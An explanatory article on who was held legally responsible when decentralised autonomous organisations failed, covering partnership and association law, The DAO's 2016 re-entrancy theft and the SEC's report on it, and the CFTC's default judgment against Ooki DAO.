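# Who was held responsible when decentralised autonomous organisations failed: the court cases and enforcement actions

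## What a DAO is, and the legal rules that decide who answers for it

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that governs money or software through code on a blockchain and votes by holders of a digital token, called a governance token. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that a network of computers keeps in agreement without a central administrator. Programs stored on it, called smart contracts, run as written whenever someone calls them, but they are not necessarily contracts in law. A DAO typically keeps its shared assets, or treasury, in smart contracts. Token holders vote to spend from the treasury or change the code, and more tokens usually mean more votes.

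The idea was inspired by Bitcoin and by a wish to organise outside company law. A DAO was originally meant to have no chief executive or board, rules that enforced themselves, accounts anyone could inspect, and members who need not know one another's names, according to the Law Commission's *Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs)* (2024), written for the British government. The term now covers groups ranging from a handful of artists to a lending platform with more than 100,000 token holders. Together DAOs control billions of dollars. Thieves have robbed some of them, and others have broken financial rules or cost their investors money. Since 2016 courts and regulators, most of them American, have had to decide who, if anyone, should answer for the damage.

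### One proposal, from forum post to execution

Uniswap, for example, is an exchange that consists of smart contracts on Ethereum and other blockchains. By late 2025 it had handled about $4 trillion of trades. Holders of its governance token, UNI, control its treasury and some of its settings. In November 2025 Adams, Ng and Walsh (2025), in *UNIfication Proposal*, asked those holders to switch on a fee. Hayden Adams founded Uniswap; Ken Ng and Devin Walsh sat on the board of the Uniswap Foundation, which made grants and supported the voting system. Until then the whole trading fee had gone to the people who supply the exchange with tokens. On one version of the exchange, the proposal cut their share from 0.30% to 0.25% of each trade and sent the other 0.05% into a mechanism that destroys UNI, which makes the remaining tokens scarcer. It also destroyed 100 million UNI from the treasury at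 once, the estimated amount the fee would have destroyed if it had run since the token's launch in 2020.

The text went up on a web forum for comment. The April 2026 version of Uniswap's *Governance Process* requires this stage to last at least seven days. A non-binding five-day poll follows off the blockchain, and a proposal needs 10 million UNI in favour to go further. The binding vote happens on the blockchain. Only someone to whom holders have delegated at least 1 million UNI, worth about $5.9 million in late December 2025, may submit a proposal for this vote, and it passes only if at least 40 million UNI support it.

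On 18 December, Adams, Ng and Walsh put eight instructions in code to the binding vote, with an explanation attached. One sent the 100 million UNI to an address that nobody can spend from. Three changed settings in the exchange's contracts to enable the fee. Another let a payment program draw up to 40 million UNI from the treasury over two years for Uniswap Labs, the company that builds the software. Through the last three, the DAO signed legal agreements, one for services from Uniswap Labs and two to protect the people who had negotiated that agreement from claims. A DAO can sign an agreement only if it has a legal entity behind it. Here that was DUNI, a legal wrapper, which is an entity placed around the DAO so that the entity, and not the members, owes the DAO's debts.

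Voting closed on 25 December with more than 125 million UNI in favour and 742 against, according to The Block's *Uniswap governance passes major 'UNIfication' proposal; 100 million token burn imminent* (2025). The code then imposed a two-day delay, after which anyone could send the transaction that set off the eight instructions, and no director or bank had to approve the transfer. Uniswap Labs announced on 27 December that the tokens had been destroyed, as Jaupi reported in *UNI Falls After Uniswap Labs Burns 100 Million Tokens*.

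In many DAOs, a vote is closer to a request to the developers. The Law Commission notes that members vote in a chat group or on a message board, and one or more developers then update the code by hand.

### Where people still act

People carried out most of the steps in the Uniswap sequence. IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, said in December 2023 that the code DAOs use is "not self-implementing", because somebody has to write it, deploy it and turn a vote into a working change.

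A DAO starts with its founders and developers, who design the contracts, decide how many tokens to create and often keep a large share, potentially a majority. They also tend to keep setting the agenda. Adams wrote the Uniswap proposal with people from the foundation, and Adams's company stood to receive 20 million UNI a year, about $118 million at that week's price.

An administrator key is a cryptographic key that lets its holder change, pause or empty a smart contract. Many DAOs split this power among several people, so that a transaction needs, for example, three signatures out of five. Someone who steals enough keys can take the money without finding a flaw in the code. The legitimate holders can often stop a theft, which is one reason a victim's lawyer will want their names.

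Voter turnout is often low, and the 125 million UNI behind the Uniswap proposal were about an eighth of the one billion created at the token's launch. Many holders delegate their votes. In the *UNIfication Proposal* discussion, the governance team of L2BEAT, a research group, wrote that its researchers had checked the proposal's eight instructions against the published specification before it voted in favour. Another reviewer found that Uniswap Labs had not yet signed its side of the services agreement. This kind of work looks much like management. Large investors, typically venture capital firms that bought tokens early, can vote in bulk, and some have publicly said they intend to.

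Most users reach smart contracts through a website that somebody runs. Uniswap Labs runs the best-known one for Uniswap and charged a fee there until the proposal set it to zero. One forum commenter thought Uniswap would not remain viable if the company disappeared, because Labs also runs central infrastructure that parts of the system depend on.

IOSCO advises regulators to look for anyone with "control or sufficient influence" over the financial service on offer. Its list of candidates includes founders, token voters, key holders, people who provide a user interface and people who profit from fees. This advice does not bind courts, and if applied without judgement it would include nearly everyone who had ever taken part in a DAO.

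### What a court needs

A plaintiff needs a defendant that exists in law, that they can notify, and that can pay. A company meets the first two conditions when it registers, because it becomes a legal person with a name and an official address. It also owns its own property, so a winning plaintiff knows to collect from the company's assets.

A DAO that has never registered anything, which the Law Commission calls a "pure" DAO, provides none of these. Its defenders can argue that it is only software, which nobody can sue. It has no office, and its members may be pseudonyms spread over many countries, so it may be unclear even which country's law applies. It may well have money, but the money sits in smart contracts that release it in response to votes and keys, not court orders.

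The law firm Kramer Levin, writing about the Ooki DAO case, pointed out that a person who appears in court to defend a DAO admits to holding its tokens and becomes a target for the whole judgment. So each member would like the DAO to be defended but has good reason to leave that to someone else.

### Associations and partnerships

Courts have responded to the argument that a DAO is only software by applying two old legal categories that need no registration. The main American cases arose in California, so the working definitions here come from that state's statutes.

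Under section 18035 of the California Corporations Code, an unincorporated association is any group of two or more people who have agreed to pursue a "common lawful purpose" without incorporating, whether or not the group seeks a profit. Clubs and campaign groups fit this description. A plaintiff can sue the association under its own name.

A general partnership is narrower and much more dangerous to its members. Under section 16202, two or more persons who associate "to carry on as coowners a business for profit" have formed a partnership, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". So people can form one without ever having heard the term, or even after expressly rejecting it. According to the drafters' comment on the uniform act behind the section, which the Maine Legislature printed with its own bill, the phrase about intent codifies how courts had always read the older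 law.

Section 16202 also presumes that a person who receives a share of a business's profits is a partner, unless the money is wages, rent, interest or something similar. A developer on a salary is therefore not presumed to be a partner, but a token holder who collects a share of the fees may be. The section also says that an association formed under a different statute, such as a company, is not a partnership, which is why a legal wrapper is worth having for a DAO.

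Partnerships and associations differ in who pays their debts. Under section 16306, "all partners are liable jointly and severally for all obligations of the partnership". This means a creditor may collect the entire debt from any one partner, who must then seek the other partners' shares from them. Section 18260 limits a money judgment against an association to the association's own property. To reach a member's property, a creditor also needs a judgment against that member and, under section 18270, must usually try to collect from the association first. In a nonprofit association, membership alone does not make a person liable, but members are liable for their own wrongful conduct. According to the California Law Revision Commission (2005), that includes directing or authorising an agent to do the wrong. Whether voting for a harmful proposal would count is an open question.

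Kramer Levin takes the harsher view that members of an association typically bear its liabilities jointly and severally. The statutory text seems to favour members here, because section 18270 limits how a creditor collects from a member who already owes the debt, and some other rule has to make the member owe it. For a DAO run for profit, the obvious candidate is partnership law.

### A worked example

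Suppose a DAO has 10,000 token holders and $5 million in its treasury. Its developers leave a flaw in the code, an attacker exploits it, and customers lose $55 million. The customers manage to identify one holder, who owns 0.1% of the tokens, ten times the average holding. Suppose also that a court decides the DAO is a general partnership and every holder is a partner.

Under section 16307, the customers can sue the partnership in its own name and the holder in the same case. They need a judgment against each, because a judgment against the partnership alone does not let them collect from a partner's assets. Normally they must also exhaust the partnership's property first, although a judge can waive that step if the property is clearly insufficient, and might well do so when the partnership has $5 million and owes $55 million. If the customers do collect the $5 million, they can then demand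 the remaining $50 million from the one holder they have found, regardless of the size of the holding.

Under section 16807, a partner who has paid more than a fair share can recover the excess from the other partners, and if some of them fail to pay, the rest must cover the shortfall in proportion to their shares of the losses. By default, under section 16401, partners share profits equally and losses in proportion to profits, regardless of how many tokens each partner holds. Ignoring differences in what each partner put into the treasury, the holder's share of the $50 million is $5,000, and the holder may recover the remaining $49,995,000 from the 9,999 other partners, most of whom are known only by their wallet addresses.

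Partners can agree on a different split. Patton Sullivan Brodehl's *The "DAO Jungle" Chronicles* summarises a ruling in the Lido DAO case in which the judge noted that an agreement can be oral or implied. A court might therefore treat a DAO's habit of counting everything by tokens as an agreement to share losses by tokens too. The holder's share would then be 0.1% of $50 million, or $50,000, leaving $49,950,000 to recover.

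| Who can actually pay | Final cost, equal shares | Final cost, shares by token |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 partners | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| 100 partners, who together hold 20% of the tokens | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Only the identified holder | $50 million, or bankruptcy | $50 million, or bankruptcy |
| The same 0.1% stake as shares in a company | Value of the shares only | Value of the shares only |

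If a company had the same loss and the same treasury, its shares would become worthless. A shareholder's 0.1% stake in the $5 million was worth $5,000 on paper, though the shareholder may have paid more or less than that. Nobody could demand more money from the shareholder, except in the rare cases where a court holds a company's owners liable for its debts. The customers would still bear the $50 million loss.

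The example depends heavily on the assumption that all 10,000 holders are partners. If only the 200 who had ever voted were partners, each equal share would be $250,000 even if everyone paid. Under section 16306, a person who joins a partnership is not personally liable for its earlier debts, so someone who bought tokens the day after the attack should be safe. A creditor may choose which partners to pursue, and the sensible choice is one who is rich and easy to find. In practice, that usually means a venture capital fund that has publicised its involvement in a DAO in press releases.

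### When a token is a security

A plaintiff who lost money on the token itself may instead be able to sue under securities law. US law forbids the sale of a security to the public unless the seller registers the offering or qualifies for an exemption, and a buyer can sue for the money back if the seller does neither. Courts usually decide whether a token is a security by applying the Howey test, from a 1946 Supreme Court case about a Florida company that sold strips of orange grove and offered to tend the trees and share the proceeds. The Court held that a deal is an investment contract, and so a security, when a person invests money in a common enterprise and expects profits to come solely from the efforts of others. Lower courts have since relaxed "solely" to cover cases where other people do the essential managerial work. A governance token fits the test if buyers pay into a shared venture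 and hope that its developers will push up the token's price. It fits badly if the holders run the business themselves, and for the same reason courts usually presume that a partner's stake in a general partnership is not a security. Evidence that holders manage the DAO therefore helps to prove a partnership but weakens the claim that the token is a security. The result can also depend on how the token is sold. In the 2023 Ripple case, a federal judge in New York held that the company's sales of its token to institutions met the test but its anonymous sales on exchanges did not.

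### What each stage of a case proves

Most DAO cases ended or paused long before trial, and how much a ruling proves depends on the stage at which it came. A motion to dismiss asks the judge to end a case early. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would add up to a valid claim, so a refusal to dismiss means only that the plaintiff may go on and try to prove them. Commentators easily forget this. Matsumura and Hopkins, in *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*, rightly describe the Lido DAO ruling as one about facts that would make a partnership "if found to be true", but later in the same article they write of "findings that institutional investors were general partners". The judge had made no such finding and had left the question of who belonged to the partnership for a later stage, with evidence. A default judgment follows when the defendant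 never appears. The winner can enforce it, but the court accepts the factual allegations because nobody contested them, so it is weak evidence of what happened and a weak guide for the next judge. A settlement proves what the defendant agreed to pay or stop doing, often without admitting anything. Even where a regulator publishes findings alongside it, no judge or jury has tested them. A verdict is a jury's decision after both sides have presented their evidence and challenged the other's, on the balance of probabilities in a civil case and beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal one. The judge can still set a guilty verdict aside if the evidence could not legally support it.

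## The DAO, 2016: a theft undone by its users and a regulator's report

The first DAO to attract a large sum of money was called The DAO. In June 2016 somebody took about a third of that money through a flaw in its code. No court ever ruled on the loss. The users of Ethereum, the blockchain that hosted The DAO, reversed the theft by changing their software. In July 2017 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, published a report on the affair and charged nobody. For the report, the SEC had to decide whether people who vote on a fund's spending run the fund or merely invest in it.

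### Slock.it's fund

Slock.it, a German start-up founded by Stephan Tual and the brothers Christoph and Simon Jentzsch, wanted to sell electronic locks controlled through Ethereum, so that an owner could rent out a flat or a bicycle without an agent. Christoph Jentzsch wrote the smart contracts for The DAO, a fund that would collect money from the public and let the contributors vote on which projects to finance. Slock.it planned to apply early for funding. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell wrote in *Seven Takeaways from the SEC DAO Report* that The DAO looked like an extraordinarily roundabout way of raising seed money for Slock.it.

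From 30 April to 28 May 2016, anyone could send ether, Ethereum's currency, to The DAO and receive tokens. The price began at 1 ether per 100 tokens and rose to 1.5 ether for later buyers. Slock.it did not limit the size of the sale or check who was buying. By the SEC's count, The DAO sold about 1.15 billion tokens for about 12 million ether, worth about $150 million when the sale closed. That was roughly a seventh of all the ether in existence.

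A contractor who wanted money would submit a proposal, and holders would vote in proportion to their tokens. Holders of at least a fifth of all tokens had to vote, with a higher threshold for larger sums. If the proposal passed, the code would pay the contractor. Profits from the projects would go back to The DAO for the holders to share.

Slock.it also picked about a dozen well-known people in the Ethereum community as curators, including Vitalik Buterin, who had first proposed Ethereum. The curators kept a list of approved addresses, and The DAO could pay only an address on the list. They were supposed to check that applicants were who they claimed to be, confirm that the code put to token holders for a vote was the code that would run, and guard against a majority voting the whole treasury to itself. The code did not limit their reasons for leaving someone off the list.

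Holders could also leave the fund by proposing a split, waiting out a week-long debating period, and moving their proportional share of the ether into a new "child" DAO with a curator of their choice. Jentzsch intended this to protect minorities, who could leave before a hostile majority spent their money, but the attacker used it to rob the fund.

### A withdrawal that started again before it had finished

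When a holder split off, the code sent the holder's share of the ether to the child DAO, paid any reward owed from past projects, and then set the holder's token balance to zero. The mistake was to reset the balance last. On Ethereum, a payment to a smart contract can also run that contract's code, and the paying program waits until that code has finished. A holder that was itself a smart contract could therefore run its own code during the reward payment, when its share had been sent but its balance had not yet been reset. The attacker's contract requested the same split again at that point.

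Suppose ten holders each own 10 ether of a 100-ether treasury. One of them is the attacker's contract, which requests a split and then repeats the request twice before the first one finishes.

| Request | Balance on record when the code checks | Ether sent | Ether left in the treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Second, made during the first | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Third, made during the second | 10 | 10 | 70 |

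The attacker's contract now stops making requests, and the three open requests finish in reverse order. Each sets the attacker's balance to zero, but only after all three payments have been made. The attacker has 30 ether for a 10-ether share, and the nine other holders have 70 between them instead of 90. If the code had set the balance to zero before paying, the second request would have paid nothing.

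Ethereum caps the computing that one transaction may use, so the nested requests could not continue indefinitely. To get around this limit, the attacker's contract moved its tokens to a second account before the last request finished, which left The DAO's code to zero an account that was already empty. The attacker then moved the tokens back and began again. Programmers call this kind of flaw re-entrancy, and they knew of it before the theft. On 12 June 2016 Tual had assured investors that a recently publicised bug of this type put no DAO funds at risk.

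The attack began on 17 June and took about 3.6 million ether. This was worth between $50 million and $70 million at that day's prices, which fell steeply as the news spread. Slock.it had no administrator key to pause the contract, and changing the code would have required a vote of the token holders.

The attacker could not yet spend the money, which sat in a child DAO whose code would pay nothing out during a 27-day opening period. Any payment after that would have needed a proposal with its own debating period, so the other users had until at least the middle of July to act. Meanwhile, a group of programmers who called themselves the Robin Hood Group, and later the White Hat Group, used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether into child DAOs before imitators could take it. This did not recover the 3.6 million ether already taken.

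### Changing Ethereum to get the money back

Ethereum's developers first wrote a mild remedy, an update that would make the computers that process transactions refuse any transaction that moved the stolen ether. Researchers then found that an attacker could use it to swamp the network with work nobody paid for, and the developers dropped the update at the end of June.

The second remedy was a hard fork, a change in a blockchain's rules that users must adopt by installing new software, because the old software rejects the new blocks. This fork made a single exception to the normal rules. At block 1,920,000, which arrived on 20 July 2016, it moved all the ether in The DAO and its child DAOs to a new contract whose only purpose was to pay refunds, without a signature from anyone who held the ether. The fork overrode the result of the theft from that block onwards but left the record of it in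 place, although people often describe the fork as rewriting Ethereum's history.

Supporters argued that nobody could impose a fork, since each user chose whether to install it. The stolen ether was still stuck in the child DAO, so a reversal would not take money from anyone who had innocently accepted it as payment. Ethereum also planned to let people who locked up ether help confirm transactions, and supporters worried that a thief with more than 4% of all ether would have too much influence.

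Opponents of the fork replied that Ethereum had worked as designed. They argued that the fault lay in one application, whose buyers had accepted the risk of using it. They warned that rescuing the biggest application would encourage later victims to ask for the same, and that governments would do so too once they saw that balances could be changed by agreement. They also objected that several prominent people in the debate had a conflict of interest because they were curators or held DAO tokens. Buterin was a curator and spoke in favour of the fork.

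In an informal poll weighted by ether, about 87% of the vote favoured the fork, but the voters held only around a twentieth of all ether. Most of the network still installed the new software, so the claim that a fork was possible whenever enough users wanted one was right. A minority kept the old rules, and their blockchain, on which the attacker kept the money, continues as Ethereum Classic. Events since have not borne out the fear of repeated bailouts. In 2017 a user accidentally froze more than 500,000 ether in wallets made by the company Parity, and the Ethereum community declined to fork to release it.

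The day after the attack, somebody claiming to be the attacker published an open letter. The writer claimed to have studied the code, found a "feature where splitting is rewarded with additional ether", and used it, and argued that a fork would confiscate lawfully obtained property. The letter's cryptographic signature did not match, so it may have been a hoax. The argument had some basis in The DAO's published terms, however, which gave the code precedence over any description in English.

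But the argument would make every theft through a code flaw lawful, because the flawed code always permits the theft. It also works against the writer, because the software that most Ethereum users chose to run after 20 July was code too. No court has tested the argument on the facts of The DAO, but lawyers for Avraham Eisenberg, who had drained the exchange Mango Markets, made a similar one to a New York jury in 2024.

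### The refunds nobody collected

The refund contract paid holders 1 ether for every 100 DAO tokens they returned. Most holders collected, but some never did. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, claims were still arriving a decade later. A separate contract called ExtraBalance held the surplus owed to people who had paid more than the starting price.

In January 2026, DL News put the unclaimed total at about 75,000 ether, worth more than $220 million. Jaupi gave a lower figure of more than 70,500 ether in *Ethereum OGs Bring The DAO back in $220 Million Security Initiative*. Both figures are well under 1% of the ether The DAO raised, but the unclaimed ether was worth more in dollars than the entire sum raised in 2016 because the price of ether had risen more than two-hundredfold.

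Griff Green, who worked for Slock.it in 2016 and then joined the White Hat Group, announced on 29 January 2026 that the money would pay for work on Ethereum's security. According to *TheDAO Security Fund* (2026), published by the grant platform Gitcoin, the fund will stake about 69,420 ether from the ExtraBalance contract, locking it up to help run the network in return for a yield. Gitcoin estimates the yield at $8 million a year, or about 4%. Community votes will help decide which researchers and toolmakers receive it.

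Green's group has set money aside for late claims, and staking should leave the original sum intact. Still, the people who made the decision had been looking after other people's money, and it seems unlikely that every buyer from 2016 knows about it. A trustee doing the same with a conventional fund would probably have to ask a court first.

### Whom the SEC treated as the managers

The SEC's enforcement staff had investigated The DAO, Slock.it, Slock.it's founders and the websites that traded the tokens. On 25 July 2017 the SEC published a report under section 21(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, which allows it to publicise an investigation without bringing a case. It concluded that DAO tokens were securities. In a statement released the same day, the SEC (2017) said it had decided not to bring charges or make findings of violations, and wanted to caution the industry. The report is therefore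 the agency's reasoned opinion on facts that Slock.it never contested before a judge. Mitchell still expected it to influence other decision-makers, and noted that the SEC ultimately answers to the courts.

The SEC applied the Howey test and dealt with most of it quickly. It treated ether as money, as a Texas court had treated Bitcoin, and found that the buyers had pooled it in a fund meant to earn a return. Mitchell counted three fairly short paragraphs on these points and four pages on whose efforts would produce the return.

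The SEC concluded that buyers relied on Slock.it, its co-founders and the curators. The founders had promoted The DAO through its website and online forums, presented themselves as experts who would look after it, and chosen the curators. They also acted like managers. After critics pointed out weaknesses in the design, they called for a halt to all new proposals until the code was fixed, and they wanted to appoint a security expert to watch for attacks. When the attack came, they helped organise the response. The curators decided which proposals reached a vote and in what order, using whatever criteria they liked.

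The SEC accepted that token holders could vote, but thought their votes gave them little control. They could vote only on proposals that the curators had approved, including proposals to replace a curator, and might not have enough information to judge them. They were also scattered and pseudonymous, which made it hard for them to act together, and the SEC compared them to the shareholders of a large company. The sums involved make this plausible. No proposal could pass unless holders of at least a fifth of the tokens voted. That fifth had cost about $30 million, and anyone seeking that many votes would have had to canvass strangers known only by their wallet addresses.

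The SEC drew on cases about promoters who had sold passive investors interests in so-called general partnerships. In *SEC v. Merchant Capital* (2007), a federal appeals court found that the usual presumption against treating a partner's stake as a security failed where partners had votes on paper but could not use them to control anything. The SEC saw The DAO's holders as being in the same position. On this reasoning, the law protects ordinary holders, and liability could fall on The DAO itself, as the issuer, and on those who took part in selling the tokens without registration. The SEC also warned the trading websites that they appeared to meet the legal definition of an exchange, which has to register.

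Mitchell pointed out that the SEC left a hard case open. Nearly every publicly traded token has scattered, pseudonymous holders. If a DAO had such holders but no curators, and the holders really did decide everything, could each holder's profits still come from "the efforts of others", meaning the other holders? The SEC did not have to answer, because The DAO had curators and a company behind it.

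The SEC gave no detailed reason for bringing no action, writing only that it had based its decision on the conduct it knew about. Plausible reasons are that the fork had given investors their ether back, The DAO had never financed a project, and the industry had received no earlier warning of this kind. Mitchell observed that private investors could still sue and would find the report very useful. Most of them had little to sue for, however, because ether traded at around $200 in late July 2017, about sixteen times its price when the sale closed. A buyer who had collected a refund and kept the ether was therefore far better off.

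### Varma's objection

In *The SEC and The DAO*, published five days after the report, Jayanth Varma, a finance professor in India, accused the SEC of suppressing and misrepresenting vital facts. Varma thought the SEC's conclusion was "on balance, probably correct" but objected to how the agency had described the holders' power.

The SEC wrote that proposals to replace a curator had to get past the existing curators. Varma replied that this left out the split, through which any holder could leave for a child DAO with a new curator. This criticism is fair and has some legal weight, because courts that look at partnership interests ask whether the investors could realistically replace the manager. But the split let a holder replace the curator only for the holder's own share, and gave no say over anyone else's money. A shareholder who sells has much the same freedom without controlling the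 company. A holder who had voted on an open proposal also could not split off until voting on it had closed, so voting against a bad proposal meant temporarily giving up the right to leave.

Varma also "could not help laughing out loud" at the SEC's statement that holders could not deal with the attack without the help of Slock.it and others. The Robin Hood Group were token holders who acted as individuals, hampered by "bad internet and family commitments". The decisive help came from Ethereum's developers, who changed the rules of the platform. Varma compared them to a government that loses a shareholders' vote and then passes a law to get its way, which would show that it had lost control of the company. The fork split Ethereum in two even though Buterin supported it.

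This part of the criticism is only half convincing. Varma is right that a fork of Ethereum is little evidence of how much power Slock.it had over The DAO, since Slock.it could not order anyone to install software. But Slock.it and the rescuers were less separate than Varma suggested, since Green worked for Slock.it. A rescue by a handful of specialists, without a vote of the holders, is also poor evidence that ordinary holders ran the fund. If anything, it shows how much they depended on people with rare skills, whether or not those people worked for Slock.it.

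Timing matters more than any of this, because the legal question is what buyers could reasonably expect when they bought in April and May 2016, before the attack. Varma partly concedes this, remarking that the tokens looked much more like securities when The DAO issued them than they did in retrospect.

Varma also objected that The DAO had no board or chief executive and that the holders handled its day-to-day administration. There was little to administer, because The DAO never funded a project. The SEC claimed that holders relied on Slock.it's efforts "by contract", and Varma answered that the code contained no promise from Slock.it to manage anything. That is true of the code, and the SEC's wording was careless. But Howey covers any "contract, transaction or scheme", so promises on a website can count too. Varma's criticisms make the SEC's account of the vote look one-sided, but they don't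 undermine its case based on Slock.it's sales campaign and the curators' powers.

### The report's standing after the change of policy

In January 2025 the SEC's acting chairman, Mark Uyeda, set up a task force to give the industry clearer rules, after critics had for years accused the agency of making policy through enforcement actions. In March 2026 the SEC published its new reading of the law, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar contracts, undertook to follow it. The SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026) begins its history of the subject with the 2017 report and later cites it as an example of the usual analysis. The SEC named a 2019 staff framework as superseded, but not the 2017 report, and stated that it is still bound by the Howey test.

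The report therefore still stands, but the SEC now describes the law differently. In 2017 it wrote that DAO tokens "are securities", whereas it now distinguishes between a token and the deal through which somebody sells it. A token that is not itself a security can still be the subject of an investment contract if the seller promises essential managerial work that would lead buyers to expect a profit. That contract can end, for instance when the seller has kept the promises or publicly abandoned the project. The law firm Chapman calls this a significant recalibration of the SEC's approach, though not a significant reinterpretation of securities law.

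For The DAO, the change would matter most after the theft. Varma's sense that the tokens had become less like securities may now have a legal basis, because buyers could hardly expect Slock.it to keep building a fund that had stopped working. Websites that traded the tokens late in 2016 would have a better defence than they had under the 2017 report. Slock.it would gain much less, because the SEC and CFTC state that buyers keep their rights over an unregistered sale even if the token later separates from the seller's promises.

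The SEC now also holds that a promise can shape what buyers reasonably expect only if it reaches them before or at the time of the sale. By that standard, the founders' behaviour during the attack was weak evidence in 2017, as Varma suspected, while the claims on The DAO's website and in its founders' other publicity were strong evidence.

A fund like The DAO probably could not now call its token a digital commodity, the category in which the SEC places Bitcoin and ether. The token's voting rights alone would not rule this out, since the SEC accepts that holders of a digital commodity may vote on software upgrades and treasury spending. But a digital commodity cannot carry a right to the income, profits or assets of a business, and DAO tokens offered a share of the returns from projects and, through the split, a share of the treasury. The SEC also counts a system as decentralised only if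 no person or group has "operational, economic, or voting control" of it. That would be very hard to argue for The DAO, because its curators controlled the list of payees.

On 18 August 2026 the SEC proposed further rules, called Regulation Crypto Assets, that would exempt some token sales from registration, and asked for comments by 20 October. According to WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026), one exemption would cover sales of up to $5 million over four years and another up to $75 million in any twelve months. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the proposal would not change the basic Howey analysis. The DAO raised about $150 million in four weeks, twice the larger limit.

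## Ooki DAO, 2022 to 2023: a US regulator sues the organisation itself

In 2017 the SEC had treated the people who voted on The DAO's spending as investors who needed protection. In September 2022 the CFTC instead argued that anyone who had voted with the tokens of Ooki DAO, a smaller organisation, had joined an association running an illegal trading business, and it sued the association in federal court in San Francisco. Nobody came forward to defend Ooki DAO, and in June 2023 Judge William Orrick entered a default judgment against it for $643,542.

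### Betting with borrowed money

From June 2019, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran the bZx Protocol, a set of smart contracts, through bZeroX LLC, an ordinary company they owned together. The contracts let anyone with an Ethereum wallet borrow money to bet on the price of one digital currency against another. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022) describes a trader who expects ether to rise against DAI, a token designed to stay worth one dollar, and wants five times the gain.

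Suppose ether costs $2,000 and the trader deposits one ether. A smart contract borrows 8,000 DAI from a pool that other users have filled, buys four more ether with it on a separate exchange, and locks up all five. The trader receives a token that represents the position. If ether rises by 10%, the five ether are worth $11,000. The contract repays the $8,000 loan and the trader keeps $3,000, a gain of $1,000 on a $2,000 deposit, before fees and interest. If ether falls by 10%, the trader loses $1,000. A fall of 20% would use up the whole deposit, so the software sells the collateral before the price falls that far.

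People who supplied assets to the pool earned interest and received BZRX, the governance token. bZeroX charged fees for loans and trades and kept part of the interest. bZeroX said it collected about $50,000 before June 2020 and about $500,000 between then and August 2021.

The Commodity Exchange Act applies the rules for futures to a leveraged bet on a commodity if the seller offers it to the general public and nobody delivers the commodity within 28 days. Such a bet must take place on an exchange registered with the CFTC. The CFTC counts ether as a commodity, and it generally counts an individual as a member of the public unless that person has more than $10 million invested. A firm that takes the customers' orders and deposits must also register as a futures commission merchant, a kind of broker that has to keep customers' money apart from its own and check who the customers are. bZeroX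 had never registered and made no identity checks, and it advertised the lack of checks on its website.

Only Bean and Kistner controlled the administrator keys. In February 2020, one or more anonymous traders allegedly manipulated prices that the software relied on and deliberately defaulted on a loan with too little collateral. bZeroX then used the keys to pause trading and withdrawals and repair the code. It could not identify the traders because it had never asked its customers who they were.

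### Giving the keys to the token holders

On about 23 August 2021 bZeroX transferred the keys to the bZx DAO, which was made up of its token holders. Kistner had explained the plan beforehand on a public call. He said that other companies in the industry were receiving legal notices, and that when regulators asked bZeroX to comply there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community". The CFTC alleged that the founders wanted to make the business "enforcement-proof". Kistner's remark fits the allegation well, although nobody cross-examined him about it.

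The business carried on much as before. The DAO kept the website, charged the same kinds of fees and still made no identity checks. Bean went on developing and marketing the software, and Kistner worked on budgets and marketing. The day after the handover, the two founders proposed that the DAO pay for marketing, development and legal expenses. The proposal passed a non-binding poll unanimously, and token holders approved it in a binding vote in September. In December 2021 they voted to rename the organisation Ooki DAO and to compensate some of the users who had lost money in a theft the month before. The theft also led to a separate lawsuit.

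The DAO could now act on the software only through a vote, so the founders had given up some formal power. It is hard to judge how much, because neither the complaint nor the settlement gives their share of the votes.

### A settlement and a test for membership

The CFTC announced a settlement and a lawsuit on the same day, 22 September 2022. Under the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)*, bZeroX, Bean and Kistner agreed to pay a $250,000 penalty, with joint and several liability. Bean and Kistner also agreed to stop taking part in Ooki DAO, including by voting their tokens. They neither admitted nor denied the CFTC's findings, but promised not to dispute them in public. The CFTC may treat the findings as true in its own later cases against them, but the founders did not consent to anyone else using the findings.

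For the period before the handover, the CFTC relied on the familiar rule that people who control a company are liable for its violations if they knowingly caused them or did not act in good faith. After the handover, Bean and Kistner were formally just two token holders, so the CFTC turned to the law of associations. Federal courts define an unincorporated association as a voluntary group without a charter, formed by mutual consent to promote a common objective. The CFTC identified the objective as governing the trading software, and reasoned that anyone who voted with Ooki tokens took part in governing it and had therefore joined the group.

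Courts have held that members of a for-profit association are personally liable for its debts, as partners are. The CFTC classed Ooki DAO as a for-profit association because it charged fees, had distributed revenue to members and had never sought to register as a nonprofit. The CFTC therefore concluded that Bean and Kistner, as voting members, were personally liable for the DAO's violations.

This test covers a great many people because it applies regardless of how many tokens a voter holds, how they vote, or whether the proposal relates to the illegal trading. It also doesn't fully define who belongs to the group. The CFTC called voting "an unambiguous way" to join, which implies that there may be others, such as writing code or running the website. The CFTC did not discuss delegates, who vote with other people's tokens.

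### Mersinger's dissent

CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented because she objected to making people liable for having voted. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions* (Mersinger, 2022), she accepted that bZeroX had broken the law, that its founders were answerable for the company's violations, and that an association must also obey the Commodity Exchange Act.

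Mersinger first questioned whether the CFTC had the power to do this. Congress gave it three ways to hold one person responsible for another's violation. An organisation is liable for people who act on its behalf, a controller is liable for the organisation it controls, and someone who knowingly helps with a violation is liable as though they had committed it. Voting in an association is not one of the three. To support members' liability, the CFTC cited three court decisions under state law, all in disputes between private parties. Two were about broken contracts, and in the third a plaintiff won $7,500 for a broken leg. Mersinger objected that the CFTC was using these decisions to impose penalties and bans that only a government can impose.

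State partnership law does cover some penalties. Under section 16305 of the California Corporations Code, a partnership is liable for a penalty that results from a partner's wrongful act in the ordinary course of its business, and the partners are then liable for it too. But this does not resolve Mersinger's main question. Congress listed the people who are liable for others' violations of this statute, and it is doubtful whether an agency may use state law to add to that list.

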